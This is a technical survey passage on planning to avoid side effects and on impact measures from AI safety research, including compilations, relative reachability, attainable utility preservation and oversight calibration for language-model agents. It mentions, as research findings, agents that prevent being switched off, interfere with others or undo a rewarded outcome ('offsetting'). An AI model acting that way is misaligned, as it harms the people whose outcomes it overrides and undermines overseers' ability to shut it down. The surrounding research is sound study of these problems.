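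Either method lets the translator switch a rule off, and it may do so when nobody asked. That risk is acceptable for rules about tidiness. But a rule against entering a room with dangerous equipment should have no fluent that can switch it off, so that neither a user's request nor a translation error can lift it. Weld and Etzioni drew this distinction between `restore` and `dont-disturb`, and whoever writes the rules has to decide which kind each one is.

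Whoever writes a rule must also decide whether it describes how things should be or only what the robot may change. If a colleague propped the door open before the robot arrived, "shut at the end" makes the robot shut it, while `restore` lets the robot leave it open. Shutting the door is right if it is a fire door, but annoying if the colleague is carrying boxes. Weld and Etzioni considered agents that clean up after other people and guessed that users would find them extremely annoying, partly because an agent cannot easily tell when a person has finished.

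Standing rules can also contradict each other as they accumulate. If one manager's hard PDDL3 rule keeps a corridor door always shut and another's requires it to be open at the end of every task, no request has a solution. A rule also protects only what its author thought of. A list that covers doors and seals does not protect a plant that the robot moves out of the light, unless the planner penalises all changes.

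## Planning for the fewest changes

If every change carries a penalty, a planner will avoid moving the plant even though the goal doesn't mention the plant. Klassen and colleagues' program rewrites a STRIPS problem so that a minimum-cost plan for the new version is a plan for the original with as few fluent side effects as possible. An ordinary cost-minimising planner can then solve the rewritten problem.

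### The rewritten problem

The program turns each fact outside the goal into a soft goal, which is to keep the value it had at the start:

1. It adds an action called `end`, which can happen only when the written goal is true. None of the original actions can happen after `end`, so the final state can no longer change.
2. For each fact outside the goal, it adds two checking actions that can happen only after `end`. One is free and requires the fact to have its initial value. The other costs 1 and requires the fact to have changed.
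3. The new goal is to have checked every one of these facts.
4. The original actions cost nothing.

In PDDL, the two checks for the door could look like this:

```
(:action door-same
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (ended) (not (door-open)))
  :effect (noted-door))
(:action door-changed
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (ended) (door-open))
  :effect (and (noted-door)
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
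```

The parcel problem has seven fluents and one goal fact, which leaves six facts to check:

| Fact | At the start | Cost after the five-action plan | Cost after a six-action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| `robot-in-hall` | true | 0 | 0 |
| `robot-in-store` | false | 0 | 0 |
| `parcel-in-store` | true | 1 | 1 |
| `holding-parcel` | false | 0 | 0 |
| `hand-empty` | true | 0 | 0 |
| `door-open` | false | 1 | 0 |
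| Total | | 2 | 1 |

An optimal planner therefore returns a plan that shuts the door. Every plan incurs the cost of 1 for `parcel-in-store`, so that cost doesn't affect which plan is optimal.

The program reads the initial values from the problem file, so the translator does not need the door's initial state. The method also compensates for some translation errors. If the owner says "Bring the parcel and leave the door shut" and the translator drops the second half, the planner still shuts the door. The method protects the seal on the front entrance, as a preference would, if the robot can go round the back without causing other changes.

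Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the lowest-cost plans for the rewritten problem correspond exactly to the plans with the fewest fluent side effects. The proof covers only optimal plans, so a planner that accepts the first plan it finds may return the plan with cost 2, which leaves the door open.

The technique comes from *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014), which showed that a planner needs no special machinery for soft goals if it can handle action costs. Keyder and Geffner ran the ordinary planner LAMA on 110 rewritten competition problems, and it found the best plan, or the only one, in 97 of them. The most successful of three planners built for soft goals did so in 34. They also fixed the order of the checks, because six checks can follow a plan in 720 orders of equal cost, and a planner would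 waste time on them. Klassen and colleagues adopt this improvement.

### Plan length

Because the original actions are free, a plan in which the robot opens and shuts the door fifty times before fetching the parcel also costs 1, so an optimal planner may return it. The robot would also take a detour of any length to avoid changing one fact. The technique doesn't require free actions, and Keyder and Geffner keep the original actions' costs.

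A small cost ε for each original action breaks the ties. The five-action plan then costs 2 + 5ε, the six-action plans cost 1 + 6ε, and the plan with fifty extra openings and closings costs 1 + 106ε. For the parcel, any ε between 0 and 1 gives a six-action plan.

In general, let k be the smallest possible number of changes, and let n be the length of the shortest plan with k changes. That plan has cost k + εn, and any plan with more changes has a cost above k + 1. If ε is below 1/n, the minimum-cost plan therefore always has k changes. We don't know n before planning, but a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so n is at most 11 in the parcel problem, which has 12 reachable states.

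Users may not want such a strict priority. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, keep the normal action costs and add a penalty ω for each changed fact. They count the goal facts as well, so the five-action plan has three changes and the six-action plans have two. With the three values of ω that they tried, and a cost of 1 for each action, the parcel plans would compare like this:

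| ω | Five actions, door open | Six actions, door shut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.003 | 6.002 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3,005 | 2,006 |

The smallest penalty only decides between plans of equal cost, so the door stays open. With the largest, the planner shuts the door.

Pozanco and colleagues also tried a faster approximation that needs no checks at the end. It raises the cost of an action by ω for every fact that the action moves away from its initial value. Opening the door costs an additional ω, and the whole five-action plan costs 5 + 7ω. Shutting the door returns a fact to its initial value, so it adds no penalty, but it doesn't remove the penalty for opening the door and still costs 1 as an action. The six-action plan therefore costs 6 + 7ω, and the planner leaves the door open however large ω is. The approximation can steer a robot away from a route that disturbs many things, but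 it can't make the planner add actions just to put things back.

### Preserving other agents' goals and routines

Counting changed facts ignores who needs them. Klassen and colleagues have two further compilations that keep the `end` idea but check policies and goals instead of single facts. One minimises policy side effects (routines that stop working), and the other minimises goal side effects (goals that become unreachable).

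The policy-preserving version needs a list of goals that agents may pursue later, a plan for each goal, and a weight for each pair. From each plan it works out the conditions under which the last few steps would still succeed. If φ is what must be true after an action a, then before it the following must be true:

R(φ, a) = (φ \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a),

provided that a does not delete anything in φ. Suppose that the domain has a fluent `door-shut` and that the guard's routine has two steps. The guard switches on a panel, which is always possible, and then arms the alarm, which requires the panel to be on and the door to be shut. Working backwards gives three conditions:

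- With no steps left, `alarm-armed` must be true.
- With one step left, `panel-on` and `door-shut` must be true.
- With two steps left, `door-shut` must be true.

The check adds no penalty if any of these conditions holds when the robot has finished. Otherwise, it adds a penalty equal to the routine's weight. All three conditions fail after the five-action plan, but the last one holds after a six-action plan. If the robot had also switched on the panel, the guard could skip that step, and the compilation would still count the routine as working.

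The goal-preserving version needs a model of what each of the other agents can do and a weighted list of goals with the agents who may want them, but it doesn't need their plans. After the robot reaches its goal, a `clone` action saves a copy of the state. For each entry in the list, a `reset` action restores that copy and gives the named agent a turn, and the planner looks for actions that agent could take to reach the goal. If it finds none, it incurs a penalty equal to the entry's weight. This is the most complicated compilation because the planner searches for the robot's plan and everyone else's possible plans at the same time.

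Both versions assume that every listed goal is reachable before the robot acts, so a modeller must first remove any that are not. If an unreachable goal were left in, its weight would be added to the plan's penalty unless the plan made the goal reachable, and the method would start rewarding the robot for helping.

### How the plans compared

Klassen and colleagues tested the three compilations on the wildlife domain and on versions of three competition domains, which they chose because agents in them can seriously obstruct each other. The agents are aircraft that carry passengers in zenotravel, robots that paint floor tiles in floortile, and hoists that move crates in storage. They set all weights to 1 and used Fast Downward in its optimal LM-Cut configuration for all but the goal-preserving problems. Those problems have conditional effects, which LM-Cut could not handle, so the researchers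 ran LAMA to completion instead.

In each cell of the table, the first number is for standard planning and the second is for the plan with the fewest changed facts. The last two columns add a third number for the compilation designed to minimise that kind of loss.

| Problem | Changed facts | Goals blocked | Routines broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17 → 13 | 3 → 3 → 1 | 3 → 3 → 1 |
| zeno-a | 7 → 5 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 → 3 |
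| zeno-b | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 → 0 |
| zeno-c | 5 → 3 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 → 3 |
| floortile-a | 6 → 2 | 0 → 1 → 0 | 4 → 3 → 0 |
| floortile-b | 5 → 1 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 4 → 3 → 0 |
| floortile-c | 5 → 1 | 1 → 0 → 0 | 8 → 5 → 1 |
| storage-a | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 5 → 5 → 0 |
| storage-b | 8 → 5 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 4 → 2 → 0 |
| storage-c | 14 → 10 | 2 → 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 → 3 |
| Total | 77 → 50 | 6 → 4 → 1 | 40 → 33 → 11 |

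Minimising changed facts removed about a third of the changes but did little to help the other agents. In the wildlife domain, changed facts fell from 17 to 13, but the animals still could not reach any of their three destinations, whereas the goal-preserving plan blocked only one. An oily cell counts the same wherever it is, so minimising changes did not favour cleaning the cells that the animals needed.

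In floortile-a, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the standard plan had left reachable. This may be because robots cannot stand on painted tiles, so a plan that changes fewer facts can still leave a robot or a painted tile in another robot's way. In floortile-c and storage-c, the plan with the fewest changes left every goal reachable, including those the standard plan had blocked.

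The standard plan blocked a goal in only three of the ten small problems. The evidence about routines is stronger, since standard plans broke 40 of 52. However, the paper does not report how many facts the goal- and policy-preserving plans changed, and those plans may have disturbed things that none of the listed agents needed.

All three methods were slow. Standard planning took half a second at most, and every compilation took at least ten times as long. Klassen and colleagues also made versions of storage-c with two or three copies of every object except the hoists. The additional objects were irrelevant to the task. Here are the planning times in seconds:

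| Method | storage-c | Objects doubled | Objects tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fewest changes | 7.0 | 44.0 | 163.5 |
| Policy-preserving | 5.7 | 48.8 | 159.3 |
| Goal-preserving | 16.2 | 21.0 | 53.7 |

Rewriting the largest version took about 50 seconds more. The number of facts to check can't fully explain the slowdown, because the policy-preserving method slowed down just as much while checking the same seven routines each time. The researchers attribute the slowdown to their program, which writes out every action for every combination of objects before planning starts, and they expect a smarter one could do better.

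Pozanco and colleagues ran a much larger test, and their exact method did not scale well either. Within 30 minutes, the planner solved 948 of 1,847 competition tasks in their original form but only 123 with exact counting and ω = 1. It solved 893 with the approximation, but unfortunately the approximation never shuts the door.

Among the tasks that the planner solved both ways, exact counting found a plan with fewer changes in 10% to 37% of cases, depending on ω. In the rest, the ordinary lowest-cost plan already had as few. This may not hold for buildings, because the domains and goals of competition tasks are often designed together. In one satellite task, raising the plan's cost from the minimum of 9 to 12 reduced the number of changes from eight to three.

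### A moved cup and a broken vase

Suppose a domain has the facts `cup-on-table`, `cup-on-shelf` and `vase-broken`. Moving the cup from the table to the shelf makes one fact false and another true, which counts as two changes. Breaking the vase counts as one. If a robot has to either move the cup or break the vase to finish its task, a planner that minimises changes will break the vase.

Part of the problem is the equal weights, which are easy to change. When the owner says "You can leave the door open", the translator could exempt the door by giving it a weight of 0. Pozanco and colleagues treat all facts alike but would like users to set the weights, or to provide sample plans from which the weights could be inferred.

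The other part is the encoding. Suppose that the storeroom door can be shut only from the inside. The robot then has to finish either in the hall with the door open or in the storeroom with the door shut. A modeller can record the robot's position with one fact (`robot-in-hall`, true or false) or with two, and can do the same for the door. Leaving out the parcel, the counts are:

| Robot's position | Door | Hall, door open | Storeroom, door shut |
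|---|---|---|---|
| two facts | one fact | 1 change | 2 changes |
| one fact | one fact | 1 change | 1 change |
| two facts | two facts | 2 changes | 2 changes |
| one fact | two facts | 2 changes | 1 change |

The world and the robot's options are the same in every row, but the planner leaves the door open in the first, shuts it in the last, and could do either in between. Some planners don't accept "not open" in a goal, so a modeller might add `door-shut` just to get around this and double the door's weight without noticing.

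Many planners already merge mutually exclusive facts into one variable, and counting changes to these variables instead of to individual facts would remove this distortion. The count would still depend on how finely the domain describes things. A robot that empties a bookcase causes one change if the domain describes the bookcase with the single fact `bookcase-tidy`, but forty if it records the positions of forty books.

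### Welcome changes and temporary harm

A planner that minimises changes also avoids changes people would like. It shuts the door even when the owner, who has a trolley, would like it left open. If the robot has to switch off a forgotten heater to reach the parcel, it will switch the heater on again before it finishes, because the heater was on at the start. The method restores a dropped condition such as "leave the door shut", but if the translator drops a request for change, such as "and turn on the hall light", the planner treats turning on the light as a change to avoid.

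The goal-preserving version is less conservative, because it ignores changes that don't block a listed goal. But it considers only whether a goal is still reachable, so it misses changes that make the goal harder to reach. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot puts a white block in a blue region during its first task, then has to move it out of the way for its second. The second task was still possible, so the first plan has no goal side effect, even though it created extra work. Klassen and colleagues mention that a variant of their definition could count such losses of quality.

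Like the definitions behind them, the compilations miss harm that is over by `end`, such as warm air entering the refrigerated storeroom. How much this matters depends on the setting. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of household tasks whose scenes have about 12 possible hazards each. On average, five can arise while the agent is working, such as heating metal in a microwave, and seven are left over afterwards, such as an open fridge or a burner that is still on. Minimising changes would help with many of the leftover hazards, but not with a dirty plate that the agent should wash before serving food on it, because washing the plate is a change.

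### Weights and goals from a language model

Someone has to provide the weights, and a language model can judge that vases matter more than cups. Farag and colleagues provide some evidence that models can at least rank harms. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 independently rate the severity of 41 household hazards from 1 to 10. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Three colleagues also compared 30 pairs of hazards, and their majority verdict matched the models' ranking in 93.3% of cases. These were easier comparisons, though, because the two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels.

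Ratings that rank changes correctly can still work badly as weights, because a planner adds them up. If moving a cup makes two changes, each rated 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, then moving five cups adds up to 10, and a planner would accept a hazard rated 9 to avoid it. It would be safer to sort the facts into a few levels and make one change at a given level outweigh all possible changes at lower levels combined. Farag and colleagues sort their hazards into four levels, but they use the levels to analyse models' mistakes rather than to plan.

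In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, a small project, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) turned a model's suggestion into a soft goal. A robot had to fetch a beer from the fridge, open the beer and put it on the table. Classical planners did this in seven steps and left the fridge open, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested shutting it. Given a shut fridge as a soft goal, the planners chose an eight-step plan that included shutting it.

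That is one task, and a planner that minimises changes would have had the robot shut the fridge without any advice, because the fridge was shut at the start. Such a planner might also have had the robot put back the bottle opener it picks up from the table. Neither the seven-step plans nor the model's own plan includes that step.

The goal-preserving method needs a list of what people may want to do next, and language models can predict tasks from routines. In *Anticipate & Act*, Arora, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 two sample days of household tasks and two worked examples, then prompted it to continue a partly finished day. It missed fewer than 0.1% of the tasks, but it mostly had to continue a pattern, because they had generated the days from a fixed list of tasks with a consistent order. They then gave the predicted tasks to Fast Downward as additional goals for the robot, which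 cut execution time by 31% compared with planning for one task at a time.

Arora and colleagues did not test using such predictions to keep someone else's goals achievable. The model would have to predict the guard's goals as well as the robot's next errand, and it might omit them. Someone would also still have to describe in PDDL what the guard can do. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting one set of goals could disturb the environment more than before and block goals that nobody listed. A modeller could reduce this risk by combining the methods, with large weights for the goals that the model predicts and a small penalty for every other change.

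## Impact measures from AI safety applied to planning goals

A planner that minimises changed facts may break a vase to avoid moving a cup. AI safety researchers met a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. A penalty on an agent's effect on its surroundings is called an impact measure, and several researchers proposed basing it on the possibilities a change destroys rather than the facts it alters.

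### Indifference in rewards and goals

Amodei and colleagues consider an agent that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the agent will probably knock it over, though the designer did not intend this. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", so the agent may cause major disruption elsewhere in the environment for a tiny gain in reward.

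Much of this argument carries over to a conjunctive goal. Suppose a state scores 1 if it contains every fact in G and 0 otherwise. Every valid plan then ends in a state that scores 1. An optimal planner leaves the door open to save one action, and it would also break every vase in the building if that saved an action.

Unlike a cumulative reward, a plan's score cannot exceed 1. An agent rewarded for each parcel in the hall can earn more by fetching every parcel it can find, and one rewarded for every minute the parcel stays there can earn more by locking the hall. An optimal planner with the goal `parcel-in-hall` gains nothing by doing either.

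A planner can take impact into account by minimising

c(π) + β · d(δ(I, π), I),

where c(π) is the plan's cost, d measures how far the final state deviates from the initial one, and β sets how much that matters. The number of changed facts is one choice of d.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base d on the states that the agent can still reach. When actions have certain results, as in classical planning, their definition of reachability reduces to

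R(x; y) = γⁿ,

where n is the smallest number of actions that lead from x to y, and R is 0 if no sequence does. The discount γ is at most 1. If it equals 1, only whether the agent can reach y matters, and if it is smaller, a longer route counts as a partial loss. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

summed over all states y in S. It averages the losses and ignores the gains.

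With γ = 1 and the initial state as the baseline, every plan in the original parcel problem has a penalty of 0, because the robot can undo whatever it does. Suppose there is now a vase in the doorway. The robot breaks it by driving straight through, while going round it costs 2 instead of 1 in each direction. The problem has 24 reachable states, 12 with the vase intact and 12 with it broken. Breaking the vase makes the first 12 unreachable, so the penalty is 12/24 = 0.5. The plan that breaks the vase costs 5 + 0.5β and the careful plan costs 7, so an optimal planner avoids breaking the vase if β is above 4, even if the goal doesn't mention it.

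Here is how this measure compares with counting facts:

| Change left behind | Changed facts | Relative reachability, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup moved from table to shelf | 2 | 0 |
| Storeroom door left open | 1 | 0 |
| One vase broken | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two vases broken | 2 | 0.75 |
| Ten vases broken | 10 | 0.999 |

The planner now moves the cup without breaking the vase. Representing the door with two facts instead of one also makes no difference, because it adds no reachable states.

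An older measure, the unreachability of the starting state, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure and relative reachability in a small grid world where the agent has to push a box out of its way and cannot restore the starting position whichever way it pushes. With the older measure, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it could no longer be moved. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

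The new measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but the penalty added by each vase shrinks quickly. Each broken vase halves the number of states still within reach, so the eleventh adds less than 0.0005 to the penalty, and a robot that has already broken ten has almost no reason to spare it. The measure also penalizes tearing a strip of packing tape as much as breaking a vase, because tearing the tape is also irreversible and puts half the states out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but somebody would still have to say what matters.

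### Attainable utility and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at how much reward the agent could still earn if it had some other task. They call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and pursues Rᵢ from then on, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

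PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the robot is in the hall with the storeroom door open and the vase in the doorway. One auxiliary reward gives a point for every step at which the vase is intact, and another gives a point for every step at which the robot is in the storeroom. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

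| Action | Vase intact | Robot in storeroom | Penalty divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Go round the vase | 10 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Drive through the vase | 1 | 9 | 0.55 |

Breaking the vase carries 11 times the penalty of going round it. Going round it still carries a small penalty because the formula counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that expects people to switch it off could otherwise prevent them from doing so without penalty. That reason hardly applies to a classical planning problem, where nobody can interrupt the plan.

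In this example, someone had to think of the vase, but Turner and colleagues' agents surprisingly avoided side effects even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards, and as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to do one thing often goes with the ability to do others, so an action that ruins one option tends to ruin many.

Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on future tasks, reward the agent for what it could do next instead of penalising it for what it has lost. When the current task ends in state s, the agent receives

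β Σ F(i) γ^nᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i and nᵢ(s) is the number of actions this would take. They make all goal states equally likely. A second version compares s with a baseline state s′ and replaces γ^nᵢ(s) with

min(γ^nᵢ(s), γ^nᵢ(s′)),

so the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been by default. When actions have certain results, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

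These measures work well for the vase, but most of them give the wrong result for the storeroom door. The table shows their results on the original parcel problem without the vase, using γ = 0.9, the initial state as the baseline and the 12 reachable states as possible future goals. The second row uses the size of each change in reachability, as attainable utility preservation does, but compares only the first and last states.

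| Measure | Five actions, door open | Six actions, door shut | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability (a penalty) | 0.067 | 0.089 | open door |
| Gains and losses in reachability (a penalty) | 0.242 | 0.237 | shut door |
| Future tasks without a baseline (a reward) | 0.791 | 0.742 | open door |
| Future tasks with a baseline (a reward) | 0.616 | 0.594 | open door |

With the door open, the robot can return to the storeroom in one action instead of two, and nearly every later errand involves the storeroom. Measures based on the robot's own options therefore favour leaving the door open. The exception penalises the robot for gaining too much convenience, but the gain here is so small that β would have to be almost 200 to justify one extra action.

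### The baseline

A baseline describes what the world would have been like without the agent's influence. The simplest choice is the agent's starting state. Amodei and colleagues call this approach "very naive" because the agent will resist every change, including those made by nature and other people. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference and show it in a grid-world restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Under relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible.

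Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this fault, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another, called offsetting. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed.

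Classical planning has no outside events, so if the robot does nothing for an hour, the world is still in state I and the two baselines are the same. Klassen and colleagues use this point to defend comparing a plan's outcome with the initial state. The robot has no reason to stop the customer from eating, because the planner's model doesn't include the customer eating.

In the planning model, only the robot changes anything, but in a real building other people do too. Suppose a colleague props a second door open while the robot is working, and the robot has to replan halfway through. If it keeps the original initial state as its baseline, the colleague's door counts as a change to undo, and the robot interferes again. If it uses the current state instead, the storeroom door it opened itself becomes part of the baseline, and the robot has no reason to shut it. To avoid both problems, the system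 would have to record who made each change.

Turner and colleagues avoid offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. In classical planning, this makes the baseline for each action the state before it. Opening the storeroom door incurs one penalty and shutting it incurs another, so the planner leaves the door open. In a similar example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent leaves the front door open on its way to a shop and the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise penalty for the vase applies when the agent opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task.

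Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish two kinds of offsetting. An agent should undo things it did only as a means, such as opening a door, but not the consequences that were the reason for the task. They point out that existing baselines either allow both kinds or prevent both, and they consider the problem unsolved.

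A planning goal solves part of this problem because it must be true in the final state, so the robot can't bring the parcel to the hall and then carry it back. But the robot can still undo consequences that the goal does not mention. Suppose the owner asks the robot to reset the fire panel, which also turns the sprinklers back on. The written goal contains only `panel-reset`. A planner that minimises changed facts will add an action to switch the sprinklers off, because they were off at the start. Relative reachability with γ = 1 gives the same penalty whether the sprinklers are left on or switched off, because the robot can switch them on or off at any time.

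### What other people can still do

All three measures protect the acting agent's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which seeks to protect the people an agent affects, makes the same point about attainable utility preservation and the future-task method. The tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can take it down again, so its relative-reachability penalty is 0 with γ = 1. The parcel robot also receives a penalty of 0 when it leaves the door open and the guard cannot arm the alarm.

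Klassen and colleagues fill this gap with goal side effects, which depend on what each agent can achieve with its own actions. The goal-side-effect score equals relative reachability with γ = 1 when the list of protected goals contains every state reachable at the start, all with equal weight, and the robot is the only agent on it. Protecting the guard requires adding the guard's goals and actions.

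In *Be Considerate*, first released in 2021 and published at a conference in 2022, Alamdari and colleagues bring other agents into reinforcement learning. A value function V gives the total reward that somebody can expect from a given state onwards. When the acting agent finishes in state s, it receives its own reward, weighted by α₁, plus

γ α₂ Σ P(V) · V(s),

where P(V) is the probability that V describes whoever acts next. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much the others count. At 0, the agent is entirely selfish.

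In one experiment, two agents each need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. α₁ is 1, and both agents act at the same time, so the first agent receives α₂ times the other's reward as they act.

| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | leaves with the key |
| between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | returns the key on its way out |
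| above 1 | −33 | −25 | lets the other use the key first |

Returning the key costs the first agent 1 and saves the second 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. Shutting the storeroom door likewise costs the robot little and helps the guard a lot.

A high coefficient can lead the acting agent to help when nobody asked. In another example, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and gets very upset when anyone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the gardener, the acting agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence at a cost of 50, which also forces a third agent to take the long way.

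Alamdari and colleagues have a more restrained version that replaces V(s) with min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. Making someone worse off then lowers the agent's reward, but making them better off does not raise it. Suppose the next person to act is equally likely to be the guard or a cleaner who cannot open doors, with these values:

| Door at the end | Guard | Cleaner | Average | Average with gains capped |
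|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| shut, as at the start | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An open door scores better under the plain average, and a shut door scores better under the capped one. The capped average better matches an expectation that the robot will leave things alone, while the plain average could suit an owner who wants the robot to be useful to everybody.

Both versions need values for other people's outcomes. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no realistic way to get these values, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If the guard's values were all ten times larger, the plain average would also rank the shut door higher.

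### Objections and replies

Impact measures are meant to protect things that nobody listed, but future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation require someone to choose auxiliary tasks. Random tasks can work well when the damage is irreversible. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects in large environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live and die by fixed rules. But random tasks for the robot would not protect the guard. Lindner and colleagues also argue that any impact measure needs some notion of value, because measuring only the size of a change does not distinguish welcome changes from harmful ones.

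Krakovna and colleagues' exact version of relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every pair of states. The parcel problem has 12 reachable states, but adding 19 more doors that can each be open or shut would raise that to about 6.3 million states, or roughly 40 trillion pairs. The usual solution is to sample. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used ten random future tasks at a time and trained a small neural network to estimate the tasks' values.

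The approximate method was less reliable than the exact one. An agent without a penalty broke the vase on every attempt, and the approximate method reduced this to an average of 0.12 times per attempt. In a puzzle with three boxes, it reduced side effects from three per attempt to about one. The exact method avoided all side effects in the smaller tests but ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A planner could instead protect a short list of goals, as the goal-preserving compilation does.

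The most practical objection is that a penalty can stop an agent from doing its job. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then earn nothing more under any auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty is 1 and, with a penalty weight of λ, the total is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does the task. Lindner and colleagues reply that this may fail where small actions have large, unpredictable effects. There, a λ low enough for the agent to act at all may be too low to prevent serious harm.

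In classical planning, the goal is a hard requirement and the penalty only ranks the plans that reach it, so the robot will still fetch the parcel however large β is. The drawback is that it will do so even if every route breaks something valuable, unless the system checks the penalty and asks the owner first.

Another way to balance the two is to limit how much worse the agent may do its task to avoid side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give the assigned task priority and reduce side effects within this allowance, which they call slack. In the parcel problem, a planner that counts changed facts will shut the door if it has a slack of one action. An owner would probably find it easier to choose a number of extra actions than a value for β. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses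 the priority, so the agent must first keep harm to others within an acceptable limit and may pursue its own objective only within that limit. This order is suited to protecting the seal or a vase, though slack is enough for the door.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Most of this research used grid worlds, but recent work applies similar ideas to language models that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects the two fields and observes that researchers have mostly tested such agents for risky actions rather than trained them to avoid those actions.

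*RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents with a reward for the outcome and a separate penalty for breaking rules, such as changing something without reading it first. On system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on the outcome alone learned to complete the tasks but broke the rules. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero and task success stayed high. On a harder benchmark that the small model being trained rarely solved, the penalty reduced harmful actions about sixfold. But the designers had to write the rules beforehand, so the method resembles a PDDL trajectory constraint more than a general measure of impact.

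The closest descendant of attainable utility preservation is the method of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Instead of auxiliary rewards, they use any set of scoring functions qᵢ, such as smaller language models that judge whether an action stays within the task. The penalty is

Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing. The system also adjusts λ as it runs. After each action it adds η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if not, α is the rate of violations the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a tolerated rate of 5%, one violation raises λ by as much as 19 harmless actions lower it.

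Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate approaches the target or falls below it if a cautious enough setting prevents violations. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the measured rates were close to the targets. But the method depends on somebody noticing violations. If the owner never mentions the open door, ℓ stays at 0 and the system becomes less cautious over time. The system also has to make some mistakes to learn, which is acceptable for doors but not for seals.

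*POLAR* (2026) checks whether an agent could undo a tool call, so it is similar to the reachability measures. It searches for later calls that would reverse the action and scores the action by how much they could recover. A call with an exact inverse gets a high score, one that the agent can only compensate for gets a lower score, and one that uses something up or affects the outside world gets 0. The search relies on annotations of how the tools relate to each other. PDDL action descriptions already contain much of this information, so a planner can search for a way back to the earlier state.

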